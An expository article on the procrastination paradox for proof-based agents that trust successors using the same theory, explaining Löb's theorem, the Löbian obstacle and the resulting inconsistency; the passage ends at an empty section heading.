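# The procrastination paradox for agents that trust successors using the same theory

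## What must one know about proofs, theories and successors to follow the argument?

The procrastination paradox is an argument about agents that act only on formal proofs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in December 2013. The agent's only goal is for a certain button to be pressed, and it does not care when. At each time step it can press the button or leave the decision to its successor, the agent that acts at the next time step. The successor may be a new machine or the same program still running. Suppose the agent trusts whatever its successor can prove, and the successor reasons by the same methods. The agent can then prove that the button will still be pressed if it waits, so it waits. Each successor waits for the same reason, and the button is never pressed.

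The argument grew out of research on programs that rewrite their own code or build other programs to take over their work. Such a program needs a reason to trust its successor, and MIRI's researchers modeled a good reason as a mathematical proof. The argument therefore uses a few results from mathematical logic, mostly from the 1930s and 1950s, about what a system of proofs can establish about itself. Readers can accept these results without seeing their proofs.

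### Arithmetic that describes proofs

A formal theory starts with a precise language, a set of axioms in that language and a few rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The theory T consists of everything provable from its axioms. "T proves φ", written T ⊢ φ, means that there is a proof with φ as its last line. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a program can use proofs to decide whether to act.

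Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers. It has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. It also has induction, which lets one conclude that every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. Induction is a schema, a template that yields one axiom for each formula. Every theory in the argument is at least as strong as PA. Some are much stronger, such as ZFC, the axioms of set theory that mathematicians usually use as a foundation.

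The language of PA has symbols for numbers, sums and products, but none for formulas or proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel got around this by giving every formula and every proof its own number, using a routine that a machine could follow. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the routine starts by giving each symbol a number. A common next step uses primes. If three symbols have the numbers 3, 1 and 4, the string gets the number 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000. Because 15,000 has only one prime factorization, anyone can recover the three symbols from it. A list of formulas gets its number in the same way. The details of the coding matter little. Paulson and Bailitis (2026), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a computer-checked development of Gödel's results, use finite sets instead of numbers, and so need neither primes nor multiplication.

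Once proofs have numbers, "the number p codes a proof of φ in T" is a claim about numbers that one can check by calculation. The formula □_Tφ means that some such p exists. It is an ordinary arithmetical statement, which PA may or may not prove. The subscript is unnecessary when only one theory is involved. The same coding works for computer programs, since a finished run of a program is a finite list of steps. A single theory can therefore express both what an agent does at time n and what that agent can prove, as the paradox requires.

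According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the logician Martin Löb formulated three conditions on provability in PA. They hold for all the theories at issue here:

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. The proof of φ has a code number, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ.
- T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Put a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ one after the other, add the line ψ, and the whole is a proof of ψ.
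- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and T is strong enough to prove that whenever such a calculation succeeds, T also has a proof that it succeeds.

Two similar formulas are missing from the list. One is φ → □φ, "if φ is true, then φ is provable". T does not prove this in general, because the rule that leads from T ⊢ φ to T ⊢ □φ requires a proof of φ, not just its truth. The other is □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". Anyone who relies on a theory believes this about it. The agent's difficulties begin with the question of whether the theory itself can prove it.

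### Consistent theories that prove falsehoods

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Every formula follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every formula in its language, including 0 = 1. The statement Con(T), "T is consistent", can therefore be written as ¬□(0 = 1). A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers, which is a stronger condition than consistency.

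Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). This limit applies only to proofs inside the system. For many theories, mathematicians can establish consistency by some other argument (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). ZFC, for instance, proves that PA is consistent. A theory's proof of its own consistency would offer little reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including the statement that it is consistent (*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*).

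Let U be PA with one added axiom, ¬Con(PA), the statement that PA is inconsistent. U is consistent, because if it led to a contradiction, PA could refute ¬Con(PA) and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But U is not sound, because its new axiom is false: no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. U also proves its own inconsistency, since every proof in PA is also a proof in U.

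A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with an interpretation of zero, addition and multiplication, in which all the theorems hold. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model of PA. Every consistent theory has a model, so U has one, and that model must contain an object that fits the description "code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". No ordinary number fits this description, so the model contains extra objects, each greater than every ordinary number. Logicians call such a model nonstandard. The "proof" that the object codes does not correspond to any finite list of formulas.

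U proves that some number codes a contradiction, but it also proves, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on individually, that this particular number does not code one. In the same way, a consistent theory can prove that an agent presses a button at some time, even though the agent does not press it at time 0, 1, 2 or any later step. Consistency is therefore a weaker guarantee than one would want from an agent's theory, since the agent can reason without ever reaching a contradiction and still be wrong about the one thing it cares about, whether the button gets pressed.

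### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if a theory T proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in T, then φ"), then T proves φ. When T proves φ, as with 2 + 2 = 4, it also proves the implication, because the conclusion is a theorem. T cannot prove the implication for any other φ.

Let φ be a conjecture that PA can neither prove nor refute. From outside PA, we can see that "if PA proves φ, then φ" is trivially true, because PA does not prove φ. Yet PA cannot prove this conditional. It has no general way to rule out that some number encodes a proof of φ, or to infer that φ would then be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that everything provable in PA is true of the natural numbers. The theorem concerns what PA can prove about that fact.

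Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. T proves □H → H because of how H is constructed, so by Löb's theorem T proves H. Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ is equivalent to Con(T), and a theory that proved it would prove 0 = 1.

### An agent that acts on proofs

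*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes the agent that the paradox assumes. The agent has a goal and a theory T, and it takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves the goal. A "tiling" agent approves a successor built on the same pattern, which approves another in turn.

Fallenstein and Soares, two researchers at MIRI, work out a closely related design in more detail in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a fallback policy, which fixes a default action for every observation, and a clever but untrusted component called the "suggester". The suggester may propose a different action, together with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as that of the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action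 if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default. The design is very similar to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier proposal for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement.

An outside observer can easily see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it either takes the default action or takes one that T proves is no worse. Besides the agent's code, this argument relies only on the assumption that what T proves is true.

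An agent's reasoning gets harder when it has to judge its own future behavior. Many formal models of intelligence leave this out. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, assumes that its later versions will choose the actions with the highest expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares treat a later version as part of the environment, so the agent has to convince itself that this version will behave well. In their model, choosing not to modify oneself is conceptually the same as choosing to do so, so an agent that leaves its code unchanged must justify that choice too.

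An agent cannot justify trusting a smarter successor by working out what it will do in each situation and checking that every action is good. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper on the subject, an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Yudkowsky and his colleagues name this point after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, and from this they justifiably concluded that it would be trying to win.

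In a formal theory, the agent expresses this kind of knowledge as a statement about "every action a that the successor takes", without naming any particular action. As Yudkowsky puts it, the successor's actions appear only inside quantifiers ("for all", "there is").

A real machine would be unlikely to base all its behaviour on formal proofs, as MIRI concedes. In 2015 MIRI defended the model as the best formal account then available of reasoning about a successor in the abstract, and held that the usual framework of expected utility maximisation did not capture the problem. Fallenstein and Soares also make a more practical argument. Logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but it suits source code, and they expect a self-improving system to use it wherever it needs very high confidence in some property of its next version. The definitions do not settle how much of this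 applies to agents that do not use proofs.

### The step from "provable" to "true"

Suppose, then, that an agent with theory T considers handing over to a successor that acts on proofs in a theory T′. Write φ(a) for "action a achieves the goal". From the successor's code the agent can prove:

for every a, if the successor takes a, then □_T′φ(a).

The agent needs something else, however:

for every a, if the successor takes a, then φ(a).

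The agent knows that its successor will take only actions that the successor has proved to be good, and it wants to conclude that those actions are good. If the agent had a particular proof, it could check each line and, provided that T contains the axioms of T′, accept the conclusion. But the successor has not yet found its proofs, and the agent does not know which actions they will be about, so it has to accept all their conclusions in advance.

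The trust schema closes the gap. For each formula φ, it contains the axiom "if φ(x) is provable in T′, then φ(x)". A single axiom, "everything provable in T′ is true", would be preferable, but Alfred Tarski showed that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language, so, as with induction, each formula needs its own axiom. A theory that has the schema for T′ is said to trust T′. Fallenstein and Soares show that the rest of the proof goes through with this assumption. By inspecting the successor's program, the agent establishes that the successor will either take its default action or act on a proof that another action is no worse. The default action is trivially no worse than itself. If the successor acts on a proof, the agent can use the schema to conclude that the action is in fact no worse than the default. The agent must also know that the successor's fallback policy is at least as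 good as its own. It can then approve the handover without predicting any of the successor's actions.

The obvious choice for T′ is T itself. An agent that keeps running has a successor with the same theory, and if it cannot approve that successor, it cannot approve its own survival into the next time step. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving program to modify itself often and to leave most of its architecture intact most of the time, and it would be strange if each small change required a new foundation for its mathematics. The agent's builders also relied on the soundness of T when they convinced themselves that the design was safe, and ideally the agent could repeat their argument about a successor of the same design. An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory without any contradiction, but then each successor must have a weaker theory than the agent before it.

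The diagonal lemma, a standard device for self-reference, readily produces a theory that extends ZFC and has self-trust, meaning the trust schema for itself. But this theory is useless, because it has □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ and so, by Löb's theorem, proves every φ, including 0 = 1. An agent with this theory can find a proof that any action achieves its goal, so its test for action no longer excludes anything. Fallenstein and Soares point out, for example, that in their model the theory would prove the absurdity that the new fallback policy is the worst of all possible policies.

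Without the self-trust, the theory may well be consistent, and as far as anyone knows, ZFC is. The agent can then prove that its successor will do only what the successor has proved to be good, but it cannot conclude from this that the successor's actions will be good. It may still approve a successor whose actions it can work out one by one, but not on the general ground that the successor reasons correctly in T, even if the change is obviously harmless or there is no change at all. This inability of a consistent proof-based agent to approve a successor by trusting proofs in its own theory is called the Löbian obstacle.

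The obstacle depends on the agent's use of proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. For agents that use proofs, the natural response is to look for a form of trust weak enough to escape Löb's theorem but strong enough to let the agent hand over to a successor. According to the essay *a simple model of the loebstacle*, the strongest such attempts led to inconsistency, while weaker ones could produce an agent that puts its task off indefinitely because it always trusts its successors to do what it leaves undone.

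## How does the argument run, in words and as a formal proof?

MIRI held its sixth research workshop on logic, probability and reflection from December 14 to 20, 2013. Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so the participants wrote up their new results during the week and in the days right after it. In *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Benja Fallenstein listed seven of these notes and described their form as "quick and somewhat dirty".

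The paradox is named after Yudkowsky's note *The Procrastination Paradox*. Yudkowsky credits the work mainly to Marcello Herreshoff, Jacob Hilton, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, who did most of it at earlier MIRI workshops. When MIRI announced the note with six others, it traced several of the results to its workshops of July and November 2013, and to research that Paul Christiano, Fallenstein and others did between workshops. So the argument is probably somewhat older than the note.

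Yudkowsky's abstract is about an endless series of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong had shown that the theories in such a series have only nonstandard models, a result Yudkowsky called the Procrastination Theorem. A series like this had seemed to offer a way around the Löbian obstacle, because each agent can trust its successor's theory without any theory having to prove its own soundness. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed one earlier in 2013, but Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, another of the seven notes, that its theories are consistent but unsound.

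The argument is easier to follow with a single theory that trusts itself. Fallenstein and Soares presented this version in 2014, first in words and then for their own agent design.

### The argument in words

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that can press the button now or do nothing. If it does nothing, its source code stays the same, and it faces exactly the same choice at the next time step.

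The agent considers what would happen if it left the button alone. At the next time step it will either press the button or leave it alone again. It leaves the button alone only when it has found an argument that a press will come later, so the agent expects a press in either case and concludes that it can safely do nothing now. It reasons the same way at every later step, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares chose the name by analogy with a person who is forever planning to do some work "later".

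The agent relies on two things here. It knows from its own program that it will not leave the button unpressed without an argument that a press is coming. It also assumes that if its later self has such an argument, a press really is coming, even though it has not yet seen the argument. The trust schema permits this step from "provable" to "true".

The agent at time 0 knows that one of the two cases will hold at time 1. Since both lead to a press, it does not need to work out which. Working that out would require asking whether the agent at time 1 will find an argument, which depends on what the agent at time 2 will do, and so on without end.

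The table shows the agents at the first three time steps. B(n) is the statement that the button is pressed at time n or later.

| Time | What the agent proves | What it does | What it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B(1) | Leaves the button alone | A press at time 1 or later |
| 1 | B(2) | Leaves the button alone | A press at time 2 or later |
| 2 | B(3) | Leaves the button alone | A press at time 3 or later |

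The row for time 1,000,000 would look the same apart from the numbers. Every agent predicts that the button will be pressed, but none of them presses it. No agent ever sees its prediction fail, because it predicted only that a press would come at some time, and a press could always still come later. Later agents therefore have no reason from experience to revise their view.

The agent runs the same program in the same situation at every step, so if it doesn't press the button at time 0, it never will. An outside observer can see this at once. The agent could in principle work it out too, since it knows its own program. But its rule only requires it to look for a proof that the button will be pressed. Once it has that proof, it doesn't have to look for reasons to doubt it.

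Fallenstein and Soares use the informal version to answer the doubt that the trouble in their formal results might come only from modeling an agent with formal proofs, since Gödel's and Löb's theorems depend on details of how such proofs work. The button argument uses none of those details and requires only that the agent have enough trust in its successor's reasoning. They add that two other formal versions had already appeared, each as an objection to a different attempt to avoid the Löbian obstacle. One was in Yudkowsky's note, and the other was in a 2014 paper in which Fallenstein applied the argument to a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

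### What the agents want

The agent's procrastination differs from the usual human kind. People who put off a tax return usually dislike the work or give today's discomfort more weight than next week's, and some change their minds when the time comes. Pressing has no downside for the agent, and the argument does not assume that waiting has any benefit. The agent does not discount the future, so a press at time 1,000,000 is worth as much to it as a press now, and all the agents in the chain have the same goal. Any agent that doubted a press was coming would press the button itself.

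This makes the failure hard to repair by changing what the agent wants to do at a particular moment. The agent has the right motives but wrongly believes that someone will press the button later. A person who procrastinates may know that waiting is a mistake, whereas the agent has a proof that waiting is harmless, and by its own standard of evidence a proof is the best reason it could have.

### The rule as a formula

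To turn the argument into a proof, one has to fix the agent's rule exactly. Let T be a theory with self-trust, and let there be one agent for each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. The rule is:

agent n presses the button unless T proves B(n + 1).

In symbols, Press(n) ↔ ¬□B(n + 1), where B(n) means that Press(m) holds at some time m ≥ n.

The rule refers to B(n + 1) rather than B(n) because agent n needs to know whether the button will get pressed without its help. Later agents decide only by what T proves, which does not depend on whether agent n presses. So B(n + 1) has the same truth value either way, and agent n can treat it as fixed.

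The definitions look circular. Press(n) depends on B(n + 1), and B(n + 1) depends on Press(n + 1), Press(n + 2) and all the rest, each of which depends on a further B. They would indeed be circular if agent n had to know whether B(n + 1) is true. But the rule asks only whether T proves it, which is a question about a particular string of symbols. The diagonal lemma provides a formula B(x) for which PA proves

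B(x) ↔ there is an m ≥ x such that ¬□B(m + 1).

In the same way, a programmer can write a program that contains a complete description of its own code. T either proves a given sentence or doesn't, so there is a definite fact about what each agent does.

The rule requires an agent to defer whenever T proves B(n + 1), whereas a more cautious design might only permit it. Steps 1 to 4 of the proof below would work with either kind of rule, but step 5 and the resulting contradiction depend on deferral being required.

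### The proof in five steps

1. T proves: for every n, Press(n) or □B(n + 1).
2. T proves: for every n, B(n) holds exactly if Press(n) or B(n + 1) holds.
3. T proves: for every n, if □B(n + 1), then B(n + 1).
4. T proves: for every n, B(n).
5. For every n, T proves B(n + 1), so agent n defers.

Step 1 follows from the agent's rule, which ensures that either T proves B(n + 1) or agent n presses. T can prove this without proving which case holds, just as the agent in the informal version did not have to know what its later self would do.

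Step 2 expands "at time n or later" into "either at time n, or at time n + 1 or later". T can prove that these are equivalent by elementary arithmetic.

Step 3 is the trust schema's axiom for the formula B(x + 1). It is the only one of the first four steps that uses T's trust in itself. Without it, T could still prove that every agent either presses or has a proof of a later press, but it could not derive the later press from the existence of that proof.

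For step 4, take any n. By step 1, agent n presses or T proves B(n + 1). If agent n presses, B(n) holds by step 2. If T proves B(n + 1), then B(n + 1) holds by step 3, and B(n) again follows by step 2. Since n could be any number, T has proved B(n) for all of them. (Löb's theorem is a shortcut here, because a theory with self-trust proves every statement, including this one.)

The derivation of step 4 considers an arbitrary agent and its successor's theory, and gives the same argument for every n at once, without induction. It does not name a time at which someone presses. An ordinary proof that a task will get done might name the person who does it, or show that the remaining work shrinks with every step until none is left. Here the remaining work is the same at time n + 1 as at time n.

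The previous steps are proofs within T, while step 5 reasons about T from outside. A proof in T that B(n) holds for every n also gives proofs of B(1), B(2) and so on. Agent 0 therefore finds that T proves B(1), and its rule requires it to defer. Agent 1 finds that T proves B(2) and defers as well. Every later agent defers for the same reason, so no agent ever presses and B(0) is false. But T proves B(0) by step 4. T is therefore unsound, and the false theorem concerns the only thing the agents care about.

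### From a false theorem to a contradiction

An unsound theory can still be consistent, like the theory U in the previous section. After five steps, T might seem to be unsound but consistent too, since it proves that there is a press at some time, yet each agent we check defers. One could then hope to keep T on the grounds that its mistake never leads to a contradiction.

T does not even have this excuse, because it can carry out step 5 itself:

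- T proves that B(n) holds for every n. By the first of Löb's three conditions, T proves that it proves this.
- T can also verify that each B(n + 1) follows from the general statement by a single rule of logic. So T proves: for every n, □B(n + 1).
- By the agents' rule, □B(n + 1) implies that agent n does not press. So T proves: for every n, not Press(n).
- If no agent ever presses, then B(0) is false. So T proves the negation of B(0).

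By step 4, T also proves B(0), so it proves a contradiction and therefore every statement in its language. U avoids this because it rules out the numbers that might code a contradiction only one at a time, whereas T proves in a single general statement that no agent presses.

The derivation uses only one of the infinitely many axioms in the trust schema, the one for B(x + 1). Adding that axiom alone to PA makes the theory inconsistent, so restricting the agent's trust to statements about the button would not prevent the contradiction.

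One can check the result without any agents. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, derives a contradiction from the assumption that a theory S proves □φ → φ for every φ. He takes a sentence γ for which S proves γ ↔ ¬□γ, so γ is equivalent to its own unprovability. S therefore proves □γ → ¬γ, and by self-trust it also proves □γ → γ. Since □γ would imply both γ and ¬γ, S proves ¬□γ. But ¬□γ is equivalent to γ, so S proves γ. S then also proves □γ, which contradicts ¬□γ. The argument requires less arithmetic than PA contains. Halbach assumes only Q, a weak theory without induction, and the condition that S proves □φ whenever it proves φ.

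γ describes a single agent that presses the button unless T proves that it will press. This would be a very odd machine, since it would refrain from pressing because it had proved that it would press. In the chain of agents, the same self-reference looks sensible. Each agent leaves the task to a successor because it has proved that the task will get done, and people at work often reason in a similar way. Halbach's derivation is shorter and more general, but the button argument better shows why someone might build a system with this flaw without noticing.

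The inconsistency also affects how to read step 5. Since T proves everything, it proves B(n + 1) for every n, and the agents would defer even without the button argument. T also proves that deferring is a disaster, but the rule does not require the agents to look for such a proof. The five-step proof is still worth giving because one would want a self-improving agent to be capable of its reasoning about the successor, and steps 1 to 4 do not appear to exploit a contradiction.

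### Agents with limited time to search

No actual machine could follow the rule exactly. To check whether T proves B(n + 1), a program would have to search through all possible proofs. If none existed for B(n + 1), the search would never end, so the program would neither press the button nor decide to defer.

Steps 1 to 4 still hold under the obvious remedy, which is to limit the length of the proofs each agent searches. Agent n then searches all proofs up to a certain length, defers if it finds a proof of B(n + 1), and presses otherwise. If it does not press, it has found a proof, so □B(n + 1) is true, which is all that step 1 requires. The definition of B and the axiom in step 3 are unchanged.

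Step 5 now also requires that the proof of B(n + 1) be short enough for the agent to find. The proof of the general statement in step 4 has a fixed length, and deriving B(n + 1) from that statement takes only a few more lines. The proof must describe the agents' program, which contains the limit, but the description grows only with the number of digits in the limit, so the proof fits if the limit is large enough.

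The limit must also grow over time, because every proof of B(n + 1) contains the number n + 1 written out in full. If the limit were fixed at one million characters, an agent whose time step had more than a million digits could not write down the statement it was supposed to prove. Its search would fail, and it would press the button. The growth can be very slow, since a limit that grows in step with the number of digits of n is enough to keep every agent waiting.

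### The version with a suggester and a verifier

Fallenstein and Soares avoid the search. In their design, the suggester supplies the proof, and a component called the verifier only has to check it. This makes the agent an ordinary program that always reaches a decision if the suggester does.

They apply the design to the button with a minimum of detail. There is only one possible observation, so the agent's situation looks the same at every step. It has two actions, pressing and deferring. Write V(press) and V(defer) for their expected utilities, which in this model always lie between 0 and 1, and write π for the action that the agent's policy selects. The values are:

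V(press) = 1

V(defer) = V(π)

Pressing is the fallback, and it has the highest possible value because it achieves the goal. Deferring achieves nothing by itself and leads to the next time step, where the same policy chooses again in the same situation, so deferring is worth whatever that choice is worth.

This fallback is as safe as possible, because an agent with no suggester, or with one that never produced a valid proof, would press the button at time 0 and get the full value of 1.

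To get the agent to defer, the suggester must supply a proof in T that V(defer) ≥ V(press), or in other words that V(defer) ≥ 1. Since no value can be greater than 1, this amounts to a proof that deferring is exactly as good as pressing. The design accepts ties, so a proof of equality is enough. If T has self-trust, the proof goes as follows:

- The policy selects either "press" or "defer".
- If it selects "press", then V(defer) = V(press) = 1.
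- If it selects "defer", the verifier must have accepted a proof that V(defer) ≥ V(press), because the agent never departs from its fallback without one. By self-trust, what T proves is true, so V(defer) ≥ 1.
- In both cases V(defer) ≥ 1.

The suggester passes the action "defer" and this proof to the verifier. Every line of the proof is an axiom of T or follows from earlier lines, so the verifier accepts it and the agent does not press the button. The suggester is deterministic and receives the same observation at the next step, so it returns the same action and proof, and the verifier accepts the proof again.

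The proof is a special case of the previous section's argument for approving a successor of the same design. That argument's assumptions about the environment are true here, because deferring hands control to the same policy with the same fallback. Its only other assumption is self-trust.

Consider now what V(defer) actually is. If the policy pressed, the second equation would give V(defer) = V(press) = 1, and it would be true that deferring once does no harm. But the policy defers, so π is "defer", and the equation becomes

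V(defer) = V(defer).

Every number satisfies this equation, so the value of deferring could be 1, 0 or 0.37. The equation only sets the value of deferring at one time step equal to its value at the next, and no later step determines what that value is.

The two equations determine V(defer) only if we also specify the value of the button never being pressed. The agent's goal is for the button to be pressed, so this value should be 0. With this addition, V(defer) = 0, and the theorem that the verifier accepted, V(defer) ≥ 1, is false. The agent has chosen an action with value 0 over one with value 1 because of a valid proof that it would lose nothing. T can also prove that V(defer) = 0 by working through the suggester's and verifier's computations and showing that the result is "defer" at every step. So T is inconsistent in this version too.

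One could instead set V(defer) = 1, which also satisfies the equation. The theorem V(defer) ≥ 1 would then be true, but V would no longer measure what the designers wanted, because it would assign the maximum value to a policy under which nobody ever presses the button.

The five-step proof contains the same gap. If no agent presses, step 2 reduces to "B(n) holds if and only if B(n + 1) holds". This is true whether the statements B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on are all true or all false. Only the definition of B, which requires an actual press at some particular time, rules out the first case. Steps 1 to 4 don't use that requirement, only the relation between each time step and the next, and T derives that all the statements are true when they are all false.

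Even a slight preference for an early press would remove the ambiguity. Suppose each step of delay reduced the value by one percent. A policy that always deferred would then have to satisfy V(defer) = 0.99 × V(defer), and the only solution is 0. The case-by-case proof would fail as well. If the policy pressed at the next step, deferring now would be worth 0.99, less than the 1 the agent could get by pressing immediately.

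## In what way does the argument repeat the proof of Löb's theorem?

A theory with self-trust can prove B(n) either by the five-step button proof or by Löb's theorem, which is not specific to buttons or agents. The button proof and the proof of Löb's theorem have nearly the same steps. Each assumes that a certain proof exists and uses trust to conclude that the proved statement is true. This reasoning is itself the proof whose existence was assumed.

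### The Santa Claus sentence

The proof of Löb's theorem adapts an old trick for proving any claim in ordinary English. Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem*, a section of a logic textbook, uses the trick to prove that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists".

- Suppose that X is true. Then the conditional holds: if X is true, Santa Claus exists.
- By supposition X is true, so Santa Claus exists.
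- The reasoning so far shows that if X is true, then Santa Claus exists.
- But that is X itself, so X is true, this time without any supposition.
- Since X is true, the first two steps apply again, and Santa Claus exists.

Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) ends with a version of this argument about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", which he added at the referee's suggestion. He pointed out that the argument never uses the word "not". It can therefore expose an inconsistency even in a formal system without a symbol for negation, unlike the better-known liar sentence, "this sentence is false", which needs some form of negation to produce a paradox.

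Arithmetic can define provability but not truth, so it has no exact counterpart of X. *Proof of Löb's theorem* (Sevilla Molina, 2016) therefore starts from the sentence S: "If S is provable, then I am Santa Claus".

Replacing "true" with "provable" leaves a gap in the argument. Someone who supposes that X is true can use X immediately, but someone who supposes that S is provable can use only the fact that a proof of S exists. They can extend a proof of S into a proof of "I am Santa Claus", but to conclude that they really are Santa Claus, they must also assume that whatever has a proof is true. Sevilla Molina states this assumption explicitly. It is the trust schema again, and because the argument depends on it, the result is a theorem about some theories rather than a paradox about all of them.

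### The proof, line by line

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

So L amounts to "if L is provable, then φ". T proves each of the following lines. The reasons refer to Löb's three conditions on provability, in the order the first section listed them.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | One half of the equivalence that defines L |
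| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | First condition: T has proved line 1, so it proves that line 1 is provable |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Second condition, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Second condition again, applied to □L → φ |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Third condition |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption of the theorem |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 and the other half of the equivalence |
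| 10 | □L | First condition: T has proved line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

Löb's own presentation is easier to remember. He first reasons about T from outside. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, since it can check the proof. L and □L together give φ, so T proves φ. Löb then observes that this short argument can be carried out in T, which gives line 6. He uses the assumption about φ for the first time here, to get from □φ to φ. The result is □L → φ, which is equivalent to L, so T proves L. The short argument then applies again, to an actual proof of L instead of a supposed one, so T proves φ.

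The proof uses the assumption only once, on line 7, and the assumption covers only T's proofs of φ. Löb's first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and the referee suggested the general form now called Löb's theorem.

The proof is shorter in a theory with the full trust schema, because the schema also applies to L. If □L holds, then L holds by self-trust, and L and □L together give φ. So □L → φ, which is line 8, and the proof continues from there without needing lines 2 to 6 or the second and third conditions. This is the Santa Claus argument with "provable" in place of "true" and self-trust justifying the step from □L to L.

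### The two arguments side by side

The button argument has the same form as this shorter route. To see this, rewrite B(n) using the agents' rule. B(n) holds exactly if agent n presses or B(n + 1) holds, and agent n presses exactly if T does not prove B(n + 1). So B(n) means "T does not prove B(n + 1), or B(n + 1) holds". In logic, "not P, or Q" is the same as "if P, then Q", which gives

B(n) ↔ (□B(n + 1) → B(n + 1)).

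Under the agents' rule, the prediction B(n) that someone will press at time n or later is equivalent to "if T proves B(n + 1), then B(n + 1)". Like L, B(n) is thus equivalent to a conditional that begins with "if a certain statement is provable". This conditional is also the trust schema's axiom for B(n + 1), so a theory with self-trust can prove B(n) in very few steps.

| | Löb's proof, shorter route | Button argument |
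|---|---|---|
| Starting point | L ↔ (□L → φ) | B(n) ↔ (□B(n + 1) → B(n + 1)) |
| Supposition | T proves L | Agent n defers, so T proves B(n + 1) |
| From proof to truth | L holds, and with □L it gives φ | B(n + 1) holds |
| Result without the supposition | □L → φ, which is L | □B(n + 1) → B(n + 1), which is B(n) |
| The supposed proof exists | T proves □L | T proves □B(n + 1) for every n |
| Conclusion | φ | Agent n defers |

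To prove B(1), agent 0 has to consider the case in which agent 1 has a proof of B(2). Raising every number in agent 0's own proof by one turns it into a proof of B(2), so agent 1 will find the proof that agent 0 only assumed it had.

In Löb's proof, this corresponds to the move from L on line 9 to □L on line 10. Up to line 9, "L is provable" is only the "if" part of a conditional. Once T has proved L, that condition is true and T can prove it, so φ follows.

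Neither argument is circular, though both can seem to rely on a proof before anyone has given it. Proving "if L is provable, then φ" does not require a proof of L. It would be circular to assume L in order to prove L, and no line of the table does so. The questionable step in both arguments is inferring that a statement is true because it is provable.

### Where the two arguments differ

L is a self-referential sentence that a logician constructs only for the proof. In the button argument, B(0) is about B(1), B(1) is about B(2), and so on. No statement in the series is about itself, but self-reference still arises because all the agents run the same program and use the same theory, so one formula B(x) describes them all. Writing this formula down requires the diagonal lemma, but an engineer could build the agents without knowing the lemma. The engineer only has to give a machine an accurate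 description of a world that contains the machine and its later versions. In a 2015 MIRI report, Patrick LaVictoire says that Löb's theorem matters to MIRI's research because it illustrates the self-reference that occurs when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

Löb's proof may not need the special sentence L either. *Open technical problem*, an online post, asks for a proof that refers to itself instead of using L, like a quine, a program that prints its own source code. The author believes this is possible and hopes it would make the theorem easier to explain. Such a proof would be closer to the button argument, in which an agent reasons about its successor's argument, which turns out to be the same as its own.

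The other difference is in how a proof in T affects the truth of the statement proved. Proving a statement φ about prime numbers has no effect on the prime numbers. Henkin's sentence H is equivalent to its own provability in T, so a proof of H in T makes H true, and by Löb's theorem T does prove H.

With the button, however, proving the conclusion makes it false. B(n) is true only if some agent at time n or later has no proof of a later press, because only such an agent presses. Once T proves B(n) for every n, every agent has a proof of a later press, so none of them presses. This effect comes from the agents' rule, under which a proof of a later press is a reason not to press, and not from Löb's theorem itself.

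### What self-trust proves about any agents at all

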